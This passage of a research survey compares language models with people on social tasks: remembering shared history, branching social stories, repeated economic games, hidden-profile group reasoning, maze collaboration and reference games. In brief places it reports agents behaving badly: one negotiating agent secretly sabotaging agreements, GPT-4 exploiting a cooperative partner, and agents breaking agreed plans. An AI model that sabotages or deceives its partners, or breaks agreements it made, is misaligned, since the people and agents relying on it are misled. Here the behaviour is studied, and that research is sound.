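On these five scenarios, the models' goal scores fell sharply even with the summaries, while human scores held steady. GPT-4o averaged 6.9, Llama 3.1 6.8 and Gemini 1.5 6.6. Llama 3.2, which was added at this stage, averaged 6.7. The human scores appear only as a line on a graph, so the exact gap isn't known.

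Poor use of memory may not fully explain the fall. GPT-4o also played the five scenarios with no memory and averaged 5.9, so the summaries raised its score by about one point. But the new scenarios set the two characters more directly against each other. For example, one wants an answer that the other wants to withhold, or one wants a comedy and the other a thriller. Models of that period tended to give way in such conflicts, as GPT-4 did in the original SOTOPIA study. People may have scored higher partly because they pressed harder for their goals. A group of people playing the five scenarios with no history would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Goel and Zhu report no such group.

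Their examples do show people using what they remember. In one episode outside the hard set, a player had to borrow $3,000 from a friend who usually offered about $500. The player remembered that the friend, a graphic designer, was busy with many drawings, offered to help with them for a share of the earnings, and got $2,000. Such examples don't show how often people use their memories this way.

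The human baseline has other weaknesses. Goel and Zhu don't say how many people took part, and each person played with a model as partner. GPT-4 was the only usable judge, because the other model they tried, Llama 3.1, could not tell good episodes from bad ones. People probably did have an advantage over the models of 2024 when the past mattered, since the models' performance dropped abruptly and the people's did not, but five scenarios and an unknown number of players are too little evidence to tell how large it was.

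### Stories with several endings

Zhou, Chen and colleagues fixed the possible outcomes in advance, so they didn't need a judge. Each of their 153 stories has a protagonist with a goal, several other characters, and about nine routes to an ending. The protagonist achieves the goal in only one or two of the endings. The player reads a scene, chooses the protagonist's next line from two or three options, and moves to the scene that follows from that choice.

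In one story, three bullies corner a schoolboy called Ming Qin in a toilet stall and demand his money. His goal is to escape the bullying safely. If he begs and hands over what he has, he gets away for the moment and can look for help. If he refuses and threatens to call a teacher, they beat him and take the money anyway. Later he can confide in a teacher, ask his father to move house, or gather friends for revenge, and each choice takes the story in a different direction.

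Each option also displays one or more of 32 interpersonal skills, such as persuasion or anger management, from a published psychological inventory. While the stories measure whether the player reaches the goal, the writers also made a multiple-choice question for each option, 2,493 in all, to measure whether the player recognises the right skill for the moment. The original line is the right answer, and the wrong answers are tempting lines that don't show the skill. For example, a player might have to choose the line that would get Ming Qin out of the stall, when one of the wrong answers gives up the money but adds a threat to report the bullies.

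The human players were 20 graduate students, who did the tasks in Chinese and in English. In each language they played 14 stories apiece and answered 160 skill questions. The models played all the stories. The percentages below are the share of stories in which the player reached the goal, first in Chinese and then in English.

| Kind of story | Stories | People | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
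| Cooperating, negotiating, helping or making a sacrifice | 106 | 64.9 / 59.9 | 54.3 / 52.8 | 52.8 / 51.6 |
| Competing | 27 | 55.0 / 40.0 | 32.2 / 30.8 | 27.6 / 25.5 |
| Causing someone a loss, or open conflict | 20 | 51.3 / 50.0 | 28.0 / 26.4 | 23.2 / 17.6 |
| All stories | 153 | 61.8 / 55.2 | 47.1 / 45.7 | 44.6 / 42.7 |

DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, was the best model overall. It trailed the average person by 14.7 percentage points in Chinese and 9.5 in English. (The paper reports these gaps as 23.8 and 17.2 per cent of the human score.) Every model did better overall than picking endings at random, which would succeed about 15 per cent of the time, but the smallest models did no better than chance in the stories about harm and conflict.

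The overall gap is based on 280 human playthroughs in each language, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The rows for individual kinds of story are less reliable because they are based on fewer playthroughs. If the 14 stories were spread evenly over the seven kinds, each person played only two about competing, which makes 40 playthroughs in all. Such small numbers also explain the paper's "best human" score of 100 per cent for every kind of story, since among 20 people with two stories each, somebody is likely to get both right.

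Models came much closer to people on the skill questions. The best model scores were 77.6 per cent in Chinese and 75.5 in English, against human averages of 80.2 and 79.1. The two tasks measure different things, and mistakes in a story add up, so this smaller gap doesn't show that the models knew what to say and failed to say it. Suppose a story takes three choices and only one route succeeds. A player who chooses well 85 per cent of the time will reach the goal in 61 per cent of stories, while one who chooses well 78 per cent of the time will reach it in only 47 per cent, which doubles the gap between them from 7 points to 14.

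### Did friendliness cost the models their goals?

Zhou, Chen and colleagues thought that the models were too nice. They labelled every option as positive, neutral or negative in tone, and looked at stories in which people had succeeded and a model had failed. To find where the choices diverged, they kept only stories with a single successful ending and compared what people and models chose at the same junction. People chose positive lines 38 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-4o and 65 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, so these models often stayed friendly when they needed to be blunt to reach the goal.

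DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit this explanation. It chose positive lines 39 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as people, but still reached its goals much less often than they did. It also reached its goals only about 3 points more often than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was far friendlier. Excessive niceness probably made some of the models miss some goals, but most of the gap between the models and people must have another cause. The sample also can't show the net effect of friendliness, because it leaves out every story in which a friendly line helped the model succeed.

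A developer may even want a low score on some of these stories. The 20 stories in the third row of the table include ones in which the protagonist has to lead another person into a loss. A model that refuses to do this fails at the goal, but the failure reflects its conduct more than its social skill.

A more basic limitation is that the test was multiple-choice, so the models could only pick from the options given. To check how much this mattered, Zhou, Chen and colleagues asked five models to write the protagonist's next line themselves. In Chinese, 67 per cent of the lines resembled one of the options, compared with 60 per cent in English. When one did, the model had picked that option in the test about 80 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two rates suggests that a model's choice in the test matched what it would have said freely only about half the time.

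### Memory in the models of 2026

No known study has rerun either test on newer models, or compared newer models with people on social goals that depend on a long shared past. It is therefore unknown whether people still have the advantage that Goel and Zhu saw. There is better evidence about the models alone, which shows that remembering is still easier for them than acting on what they remember.

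Models still perform worse with long histories. In *MemOps* (2026), a test of memory in long conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.916 when the relevant passages were nearby and 0.790 when they were in a long history. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.848 to 0.663.

*One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured remembering information and using it as separate skills, with 50 real group chats in which an AI assistant had taken part. In one chat, nine people planning a trip agree to leave on 1 May and later move the departure to 30 April. Someone then asks the assistant to post a reminder about tickets and costs. A good reply uses the new date and counts all nine travellers, though the request mentions neither. Given the whole chat, GPT-5.6-terra scored 0.505 out of 1 on requests that depended on a single remembered fact, but 0.303 when an old fact conflicted with a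 newer one. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.473 and 0.371 on the same two kinds of request.

Condensing the history helped GPT-4o in Goel and Zhu's experiment, but it made matters worse here. With the best of the memory systems, which store a digest of the chat and fetch pieces of it on request, GPT-5.6-terra recalled more facts than with the whole chat (0.621 against 0.570), but its score for using them fell from 0.431 to 0.247. This difference from the earlier result may arise partly because newer models handle long texts better than GPT-4o did. Goel and Zhu's agents also had every summary in view at all times, whereas these systems had to select the facts that seemed relevant to each request. Poor selection explains only part of the problem. Of the facts that the systems could recall but left out of their replies, 36 per cent never reached the model, while the other 64 per cent reached it but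 went unused.

A similar gap appears in negotiation. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate 20 projects in succession, while one agent secretly tried to prevent any agreement. A deal needed four votes, so the other agents could pass one without the saboteur. After each negotiation the agents rated how far they trusted one another, and only these ratings carried over to the next. In one setting, agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast put the saboteur last in at least 91 per cent of their ratings. Yet when they saw ratings made by their own criteria, they reached agreement in 45.0 per cent of negotiations, no better than the 45.5 per cent they reached without ratings.

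Agreement rose to 68.5 per cent when Sarker and colleagues added instructions on how to use the ratings in proposals and votes. With the same instructions but random ratings, agreement was 55.5 per cent, so the memory itself helped once the agents had been told how to use it. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its partners more accurately than Grok but gained less from doing so.

Memory can also make an agent behave more like a person without making it more successful. In *mini-psych-agent* (2026), which covers 25 psychological tasks, three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, behaved more like human participants when they could see their own earlier interactions. A compact record of those interactions produced much of this effect. On some tasks, the models became more humanlike but did not perform better.

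A model can also carry experience forward through training. Luo (2026), in *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence*, repeatedly trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its own attempts at tasks such as settling a birthday party's budget. The model ended up completing as many of these tasks as Gemini 3 Flash. A small model can therefore improve with practice, though this is different from remembering what a particular friend likes.

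Researchers can use bargaining to check an agent's use of memory without a judge model. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), an agent runs an online business for a simulated year and buys from the same suppliers repeatedly. Each supplier has a fixed, hidden minimum price, and the agent has to keep its own record of past deals. A supplier that once sold for 70 can accept 70 again, so an agent that opens the next round at 75 has forgotten the earlier price or failed to use it.

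## Cooperating and taking turns in repeated two-player games

Researchers can also test how an agent uses past interactions with repeated games, which require no conversation. Two players choose between the same options each round, see what the other chose, and collect points under fixed rules. The points measure success exactly, and the choices show how each player behaved, so nobody has to rate a transcript.

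In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five language models play two-player games repeated for ten rounds. The models were GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2, so the results describe the technology of 2023. Before each choice, a model received the rules, along with the choices and scores from all earlier rounds. It answered with F or J, neutral labels used so that a model couldn't pick "cooperate" just because the word sounds kind.

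The models first played all 144 two-player, two-option games mentioned earlier. To score each model, Akata and colleagues divided its points by the most it could have earned if the other player had helped it in every round. GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.85. It scored 0.87 in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating, and 0.80 in games where both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. Akata and colleagues then looked closely at one game of each kind.

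### A single defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is the player's points and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Player defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 10 instead of 8 if the partner cooperates and 5 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But both players earn more if they both cooperate (8 each) than if they both defect (5 each).

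Repetition gives players a reason to cooperate, because a partner can punish a defection in the next round. In the last round, that reason disappears if both players know it is the last. In a ten-round game, a purely selfish player therefore defects in round ten. Nothing done in round nine can change that, so the same player also defects in round nine, and likewise in every earlier round. People often cooperate despite this argument, which game theorists call backward induction.

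GPT-4 began by cooperating but stopped for good after its partner defected once. When paired with a simple program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 defected in every round after the first. It scored 0 in the first round and 10 in each of the others, for a total of 90, while the program scored 10. If GPT-4 had kept cooperating, it would have scored 72 and the program 82, so defecting raised its own score by 18 points and lowered the program's by 72.

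GPT-4 played well if judged by its own points, but its tactic worked only because the program kept cooperating while GPT-4 exploited it. If its partner had also stopped cooperating, GPT-4 would have earned 45 points in those nine rounds instead of 72.

Akata and colleagues reordered and renamed the options, changed points to dollars or coins, and added cover stories. In nearly every version, GPT-4 and the program both cooperated in at most a tenth of the rounds. GPT-4 hadn't simply misread its partner, because it defected in all ten rounds even when told that the partner would defect once and then cooperate. Always defecting earns 95 points, the highest possible score against that program. GPT-4 did start to cooperate again when told that other players sometimes make mistakes, a hint that also makes people more forgiving.

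### Why taking turns pays in the Battle of the Sexes

In the second game, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they go to different places, neither gets anything.

| | Partner chooses football | Partner chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player chooses ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People who play this game repeatedly often settle into taking turns, with football in one round and ballet in the next. Akata and colleagues therefore wrote a program that alternates, starting with the option the other player prefers. The table compares two strategies for playing with this program: always choosing football, as GPT-4 did, and alternating too.

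| Round | Program's choice | Points if the player always chooses football | Points if the player alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Football | 10, 7 | 10, 7 |
| 2 | Ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |
| 3 | Football | 10, 7 | 10, 7 |
| 4 | Ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |
| All ten rounds | | 50, 35 | 85, 85 |

Because GPT-4 insisted on football, it earned 35 fewer points and the program earned 50 fewer. Unlike the grudge in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this hurt both players.

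The players could also avoid rounds in which neither scores if the partner always gave in and went to football. They would then earn 100 and 70 points, the same total of 170 as when they alternate. But the partner has little reason to accept that, and two players who each wait for the other to give in earn nothing. If each player tossed their own coin every round, they would earn only 42.5 points each on average. Taking turns earns the full 170 and divides it equally, which makes it easier for both to accept.

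GPT-4 still had a higher average score in this game than the other models, because insisting on its preferred option works well when the partner gives in. It did worse with partners who often chose ballet. Akata and colleagues gradually changed the points until ballet became the better option for GPT-4. It then chose ballet every time and still didn't alternate.

### Asking for a prediction first

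GPT-4 could predict the program's choices but failed to adapt to them. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next choice, it was right from round five onwards as a player, and from round three when it only watched the same game between two other players. Riemer and colleagues describe this gap between predicting a partner and adapting to one. By their measure, GPT-4's regret was 3.5 points a round, which is the 35 points it lost divided by ten rounds.

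Akata and colleagues closed much of the gap by changing the prompt. With their method, called social chain-of-thought, the model first predicts the other player's choice and then uses that prediction to make its own. GPT-4 started alternating in round five with this prompt. A player who chooses football for four rounds and alternates for the other six earns 71 points when playing with the program, compared with 50 for choosing football every round.

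Only the scaffold had changed, which suggests that GPT-4 had the information it needed but did not use it unless the prompt made it take the prediction into account.

### GPT-4 with human partners

Akata and colleagues then recruited 195 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They paid each person £3 plus a bonus of up to £2 based on points. Everyone played ten rounds of each game, in random order. One group played with ordinary GPT-4, and the other with GPT-4 using the predict-first prompt. The instructions said that the partner could be a person or an artificial agent, which matters because people may play differently if they know their partner is an AI.

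The table shows how the predict-first group differed from the other group. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the results are if the prompt makes a difference than if it makes none. A value of 1 favours neither possibility, and a value below 1 favours no difference.

| Game | Measure | With the predict-first prompt | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | Person's score | Higher | 80.6 |
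| Battle of the Sexes | Both choose the same option | More often | 13.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Person's score | No clear difference | 0.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both cooperate | Slightly more often | 6.5 |

The prompt clearly helped people in the game that rewards coordination. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it led to more mutual cooperation but did not raise people's scores. This could happen if some of the new cooperative rounds, which earned the person 8 points, replaced rounds in which the person had earned 10 by defecting while GPT-4 cooperated.

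After each game, participants guessed whether they had played with a person. They guessed "human" more often when GPT-4 used the predict-first prompt. The published statistics for this effect are inconsistent, so its size is uncertain.

The experiment did not pair people with each other, so it lacks a human baseline. It shows that one version of GPT-4 was a better partner than another, but not how either compared with an ordinary person in the same role. The evidence that people take turns comes from earlier research done under different conditions.

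### How typical the models' choices are

Other studies of these games have measured how closely AI agents' play resembles people's, instead of how well the agents do. *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 88,595 people, mostly college or high school students, who had played classic economic games on a teaching platform. The games included a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma and several games about sharing money. Each chatbot played every role 30 times, though it only stated what it would do, since nobody could pay it.

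Mei and colleagues drew one choice at random from the chatbot and one from the human players, then checked which was more common among people. Averaged over all the games, GPT-4's choice was more common 45.2 per cent of the time and less common 31.3 per cent of the time, with ties in the rest. If both choices had come from randomly drawn people, each would have been the more common one equally often. By this standard, GPT-4's choices were more typical of people than a randomly drawn person's, while GPT-3.5's were less typical.

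GPT-4 did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it cooperated too often. In the first round, 45.1 per cent of people cooperated and 54.9 per cent defected, so defecting counted as the more human choice. GPT-4 cooperated 91.7 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 76.7 per cent. When GPT-4's choice was compared with a person's, the chance that GPT-4 had cooperated and the person had defected was 0.917 × 0.549, or about 0.50, so GPT-4 lost about half of these comparisons and won fewer than 4 per cent.

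The test rewards typical choices, so a chatbot that always made the most common human choice would never lose, even though no group of people behaves so uniformly. In two of the games, GPT-4 offered the other player exactly half of the money every time, while people's offers varied widely. A simulated society made up of copies of GPT-4 would lack both the selfish players and the unusually generous ones.

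GPT-4 appears generous in this study and selfish in the one by Akata and colleagues, but in both it usually opened by cooperating. The 91.7 per cent figure comes from first rounds, before a partner could have defected. The studies differ over the chatbot's apparent aim. Mei and colleagues found that the chatbots' choices best fitted an aim of maximising the average of both players' points. With the points in the Prisoner's Dilemma table above, exploiting a cooperative partner yields an average of 5 and cooperating yields 8, so a player with that aim would not keep defecting against a partner who had gone back to cooperating.

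In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three models play 100-round games against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 mostly defected against opponents that cooperated less than about two-thirds of the time, and switched sharply to cooperating above that rate. GPT-3.5 shifted towards cooperation more gradually as the opponent's rate increased. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds unless its opponent always cooperated, in which case it nearly always cooperated too.

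Fontana and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do and that Llama 3 behaved more like people. The human data come from earlier experiments in which people played each other, whereas the models played programs that chose their moves at random. Such a program doesn't respond to what its opponent does, so defecting in every round earns the most points. The more cooperative models therefore lost points by cooperating, and people playing the same programs might have learned to defect.

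In the long games, Llama 2 switched to defecting within about ten rounds against an opponent that always defected. But when its prompt contained the whole history, it gradually started cooperating again, and did so fully after round 50. Fontana and colleagues therefore gave the models only the ten latest rounds, so the published results depend on that choice.

A fairer design gives people and models the same opponents. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) does this with programmed opponents in two competitive games, including rock-paper-scissors. The comparison is still imperfect because each person faced opponents at three levels of reasoning, while each run of a model faced only one level.

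Training may be one reason why chatbots' choices differ from people's. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well models predict the choices of Akata and colleagues' 195 participants. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models that developers had trained further to give answers people approve of. The base model predicted people's choices better in 81 of 94 comparisons. Over a wider set of games, the further-trained versions predicted better in the first round, but the base models did better once the players had a history together. People retaliate and hold back in ways they might not recommend, and further training seems to make models worse at predicting this. The study tested only prediction, so it doesn't show that base models would play more like people.

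Suitably calibrated models can still reproduce overall patterns of human cooperation without being given invented personal backgrounds, according to *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025). A matching average is useful for forecasting how a group will behave, but it doesn't mean that any single run resembles a person.

### What newer models do

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models using the same prompt structure as Akata and colleagues and the same points for the Battle of the Sexes. The larger models played only against fixed programs, including tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last choice. The table shows the percentage of the time six of the larger models cooperated, pooled over ten games that include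 four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Model | Overall | Just after the partner cooperated | Just after the partner defected | Last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0 | 34.0 | 1.8 | – |

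Like GPT-4, these models retaliated quickly, almost never cooperating in the round after a partner defected. Whether they also hold permanent grudges is less clear. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders because they cooperated so rarely after a defection, but tit-for-tat never cooperates at that point either, and it forgives as soon as its partner cooperates again. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 92.8 per cent of its partners' cooperative moves. Several of those partners mixed cooperation with defection, so it probably did resume cooperating when they did, though the figure also includes partners who never defected.

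The models differed more in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the games in round nine but in none in round ten, when its partner could no longer respond. GPT-4 did not change its play at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated more than half the time, which lowered its own score. In earlier experiments, people cooperated in about 10 to 20 per cent of final rounds, so Claude was much more cooperative than people and Gemini was less cooperative than they were.

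Language models are not generally more cooperative than people. Among the smaller models, which all faced the same opponents, OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso compares these rates with a human average of about 37 per cent, but that figure comes from single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, where players have no later rounds to consider.

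Affonso also reports a 48-fold gap in cooperation rates between the most cooperative model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the least, GPT-5 Nano. However, Claude played only against programs, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models, many of which defected often. Cooperation rates still vary widely among models with the same opponents, from 23.0 to 71.5 per cent for the larger models and from 1.5 to 56.8 per cent for the smaller ones. Each larger model played each pairing only once, so small differences between them mean little.

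Reasoning before each choice had little effect on how often models cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 per cent of the time with reasoning and 39.8 per cent without it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5 per cent of the time with reasoning and 28.5 per cent without it. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cooperated somewhat more often than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3 (36.6 per cent compared with 31.0 per cent).

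These results don't show whether newer models take turns. One of the programs in the Battle of the Sexes alternated, but Affonso reports only a coordination score averaged over six games, which ranges from 0.62 to 0.85. One of the six is matching pennies, in which one player wins only when the two choices differ, so even a high average would be little evidence of taking turns. A model that reasons privately might predict its partner's move without a special prompt, which GPT-4 did not do, but the average can't show this.

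Affonso's tests had no human players, and *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) included only ten. The players faced a Prisoner's Dilemma opponent that changed its strategy partway through. According to the paper's table, the AI adjusted after 3.7 rounds on average and people after 5.4, but according to its introduction, the models adapted more slowly. The table also shows the AI cooperating more after the change, while the conclusion reports that people did. Given these contradictions and the small number of participants, the study can't show whether AI or people adapt better.

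## Pooling information in a group with one shared goal

Players in repeated games see the same rules and scores but run into trouble because their interests differ. A group whose members all want the same outcome can also fail if each member knows something the others don't. In a purely cooperative task, nobody gains by bluffing or holding out, so a poor result points to how the group communicates and reasons.

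### A choice that no member can get right alone

Suppose three clinic managers have to choose between two candidates for receptionist, Reed and Silva. All three want to hire the better candidate, and each fact below counts equally.

| Fact | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| Reed has ten years' experience | All three managers |
| Reed can start on Monday | All three managers |
| Silva speaks the language of most patients | First manager only |
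| Silva's last employer would gladly rehire her | Second manager only |
| Silva already knows the booking software | Third manager only |

Each manager knows two points for Reed and one for Silva, so all three start out preferring Reed. Together they know three points for Silva and the same two for Reed, so Silva is the right choice. If the first two managers mention their private facts and the third keeps quiet, the first two see a tie.

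Psychologists have used this setup, called a hidden-profile task, to study human groups since the 1980s. Groups often fail because members talk mostly about the facts they all know, which in this case favour Reed. To check that the problem isn't too hard, researchers also test groups in which every member has all the facts. The drop in accuracy when the facts are divided shows how far groups fall short in pooling them.

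### People and GPT-4.1 planning an evacuation

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave the same tasks to groups of four people and groups of four language-model agents in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*. In one task, four village leaders must choose among three refuges. They all know that West City has hotels ready, East Town offers shelter, and a mudslide has blocked the road to North Hill. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that the truck has reported a fire blocking all traffic. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the villagers should walk to North Hill.

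Each member chose a refuge, discussed the choice with the others, and then chose again. Nobody knew that the others had different facts. The human participants, recruited through Prolific, chatted for 15 minutes. They earned a dollar for a correct final answer, plus another if the rest of the group was also correct. The agents spoke in a fixed order for 15 rounds, one or two sentences at a time.

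The table gives the percentage of members who chose correctly, averaged over three such scenarios, in the revised version of the paper.

| Group | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All facts given to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

GPT-4.1 reasoned better than people when it had all the facts, but did worse than them when it had to find the facts through discussion. After discussion, people reached 64 per cent of their full-information accuracy, while GPT-4.1 reached only 32 per cent of its own.

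The human lead is less certain than these figures suggest. In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 20.0 per cent after discussion, compared with 15.6 per cent for people, and discussion had not helped people. The revised version includes human sessions from August 2025, but the total is still only 24 groups, eight for each scenario. Members of a group also influence one another, so the 96 participants provide much less evidence than 96 independent answers would.

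In the first version, GPT-4.1 did worst in the North Hill scenario, where discussion raised its accuracy only from 0 to 3.3 per cent. People did better in this scenario. Its shared facts mention that elderly people and children may need help walking, and Li and colleagues suggest the agents were more reluctant than people to choose an option that might seem uncaring.

The revised version extends the test to 65 tasks and 15 models, but most of the tasks had no human players. Groups of agents averaged 30.1 per cent with divided facts, while a single agent with all the facts averaged 80.7. Part of this gap arises because Li and colleagues, selecting from tasks written by a model, looked for ones that an agent could usually solve with all the facts but rarely without them. Discussion should still have closed the gap, but mostly did not. *Consilience* (2026), a later attempt to improve such discussions,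 reports that larger models and better reasoners did not reliably do better. It also criticises the fixed speaking order, which prevents a group from pursuing a missing fact when one comes to light.

### Telling the members to agree or to argue

Li and colleagues also tested whether the agents were too agreeable. They gave GPT-4.1 five instructions, from aiming for consensus to rejecting every attempt at agreement. As the instructions became more hostile, the share of individual members who ended with the right answer rose from 17.8 to 33.9 per cent.

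The share of groups in which a majority of members found the right answer peaked at 20.0 per cent under a moderately cooperative instruction and fell to zero under the most hostile one. A third of the members in the most hostile groups found the right answer, but no group of four had the three needed for a majority. Whether arguing helps therefore depends on whether the group needs one good answer or a joint decision. The human groups received no such instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would respond the same way.

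### Solving a maze alone and in pairs

In a hidden-profile task, members have to realise that they hold different facts and then combine them. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, removed most of the first difficulty by giving two agents maps of the same maze with different parts visibly missing. Each map was a six-by-six grid of symbols, with question marks over about half the squares. The agents had to agree on every move but could describe the maze however they liked.

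The score measures progress towards the goal:

score = (*a* − *b*) / *a*

Here *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and *b* is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route takes eight steps and the pair stops two steps short, the score is (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models alone with the whole map, alone with both half-maps, and in mirror-play, where a model is paired with a copy of itself and each has one half-map. About half the models were nearly perfect with the whole map. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two half-maps on their own, but almost all did worse in pairs than alone, so combining the maps was only part of the difficulty.

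Some pairs never agreed on what their words meant. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, one agent used (1,2) to mean row 1, column 2, and the other took it to mean column 1, row 2. The start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which mean the same in either system, so the agents had no early warning. Psychologists call the process of reaching a shared understanding "grounding", and the resulting understanding "common ground".

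The opening message made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 opened by defining its coordinates and asking for the missing squares, while the weaker GPT-4.1-mini explained its symbols but not its coordinates. Together, they scored 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, partly because each tended to copy the other's style. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini also did much better when o3 wrote just the first message for them.

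Davidson and colleagues found that these models lose accuracy when they have to work with a partner. They did not test people, and two people with half a map each might also do worse than one person with both halves.

In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) used the same mazes to study what agents should tell each other when messages have to be short. Naming only the best move hides how strong the evidence for it is. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are choosing between left and right. Alice's first piece of evidence makes left 70 per cent likely to be correct, Bob's lowers that to 55, and a second piece from Alice lowers it to 45. If they exchange percentages, they end up choosing right. If they name only the likelier option, Alice says left and so does Bob. Alice can't tell that Bob's evidence pointed the other way, so she says left again. This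 example comes from a mathematical model in which naming only the likelier option leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

Stated probabilities help only if they are accurate. When Shi and colleagues asked pairs of language models to state probabilities in the maze task, the pairs often did no better than when they just named a move. Results improved for every model tested when the probabilities were adjusted to match how often such statements had proved right. This study had no human players either.

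### Agreements that the agents don't keep

Agents can also reach a sensible agreement and then act against it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had two agents buy materials from a limited supply. Each had private projects, such as turning three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. They each sent up to five messages and then placed their orders separately. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any material, neither agent scored. Each game lasted four rounds.

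Some versions put the agents' interests in conflict, but in the fully compatible version both could achieve their own best result at once. All the models had found the best joint plan for each scenario when they worked alone with full information. In mirror-play, where two copies of the same model play together, GPT-5 mini reached the best joint result in 86.9 per cent of rounds of the compatible version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79.4 per cent, and Qwen 3.5 Flash in only 43.8 per cent. Talking clearly helped, since the average without any messages was 39.7 per cent.

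Yao and colleagues then showed both agents all the projects before the conversation began, using pairs of GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Missing information does not seem to have been the only problem, because the share of best results in the compatible version fell from 69.4 to 64.4 per cent. Across all versions, the agents became twice as likely to repeat a plan that could have been improved. They also broke agreements in 13.8 per cent of rounds, compared with 14.8 per cent before, according to a judge model. In some of these cases, the agent that had proposed a split worked out a new order without referring to its own proposal.

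Yao and colleagues found a weakness in how these agents act on what they discuss. They did not test the largest models or human pairs, so the study does not show whether people would keep to their plans any better.

### Describing baskets to a partner

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest recent comparison with people because it covers every combination of person and model. One player, the director, sees 12 pictures of baskets in a set order and describes them in a text chat. The other, the matcher, has the same pictures plus four others and tries to put the right 12 in the same order. The baskets have no obvious names, so the players have to invent some. They play four rounds, with the baskets in a new order each time.

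The human participants came from Prolific. The model was GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model at the time, with its private reasoning turned off so that it would reply quickly.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 (per cent) | Average change per round (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92 | −5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85 | −15.3 |
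| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 |

Human pairs passed 90 per cent by round four, while pairs of GPT-5.2 fell to 77 per cent. People also used fewer words as the rounds went on. For example, one pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket that had taken them two rounds of discussion to identify. Pairs of GPT-5.2 used about three times as many words as human pairs in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds. As matcher, the model often repeated a long description where a person would have typed "got it".

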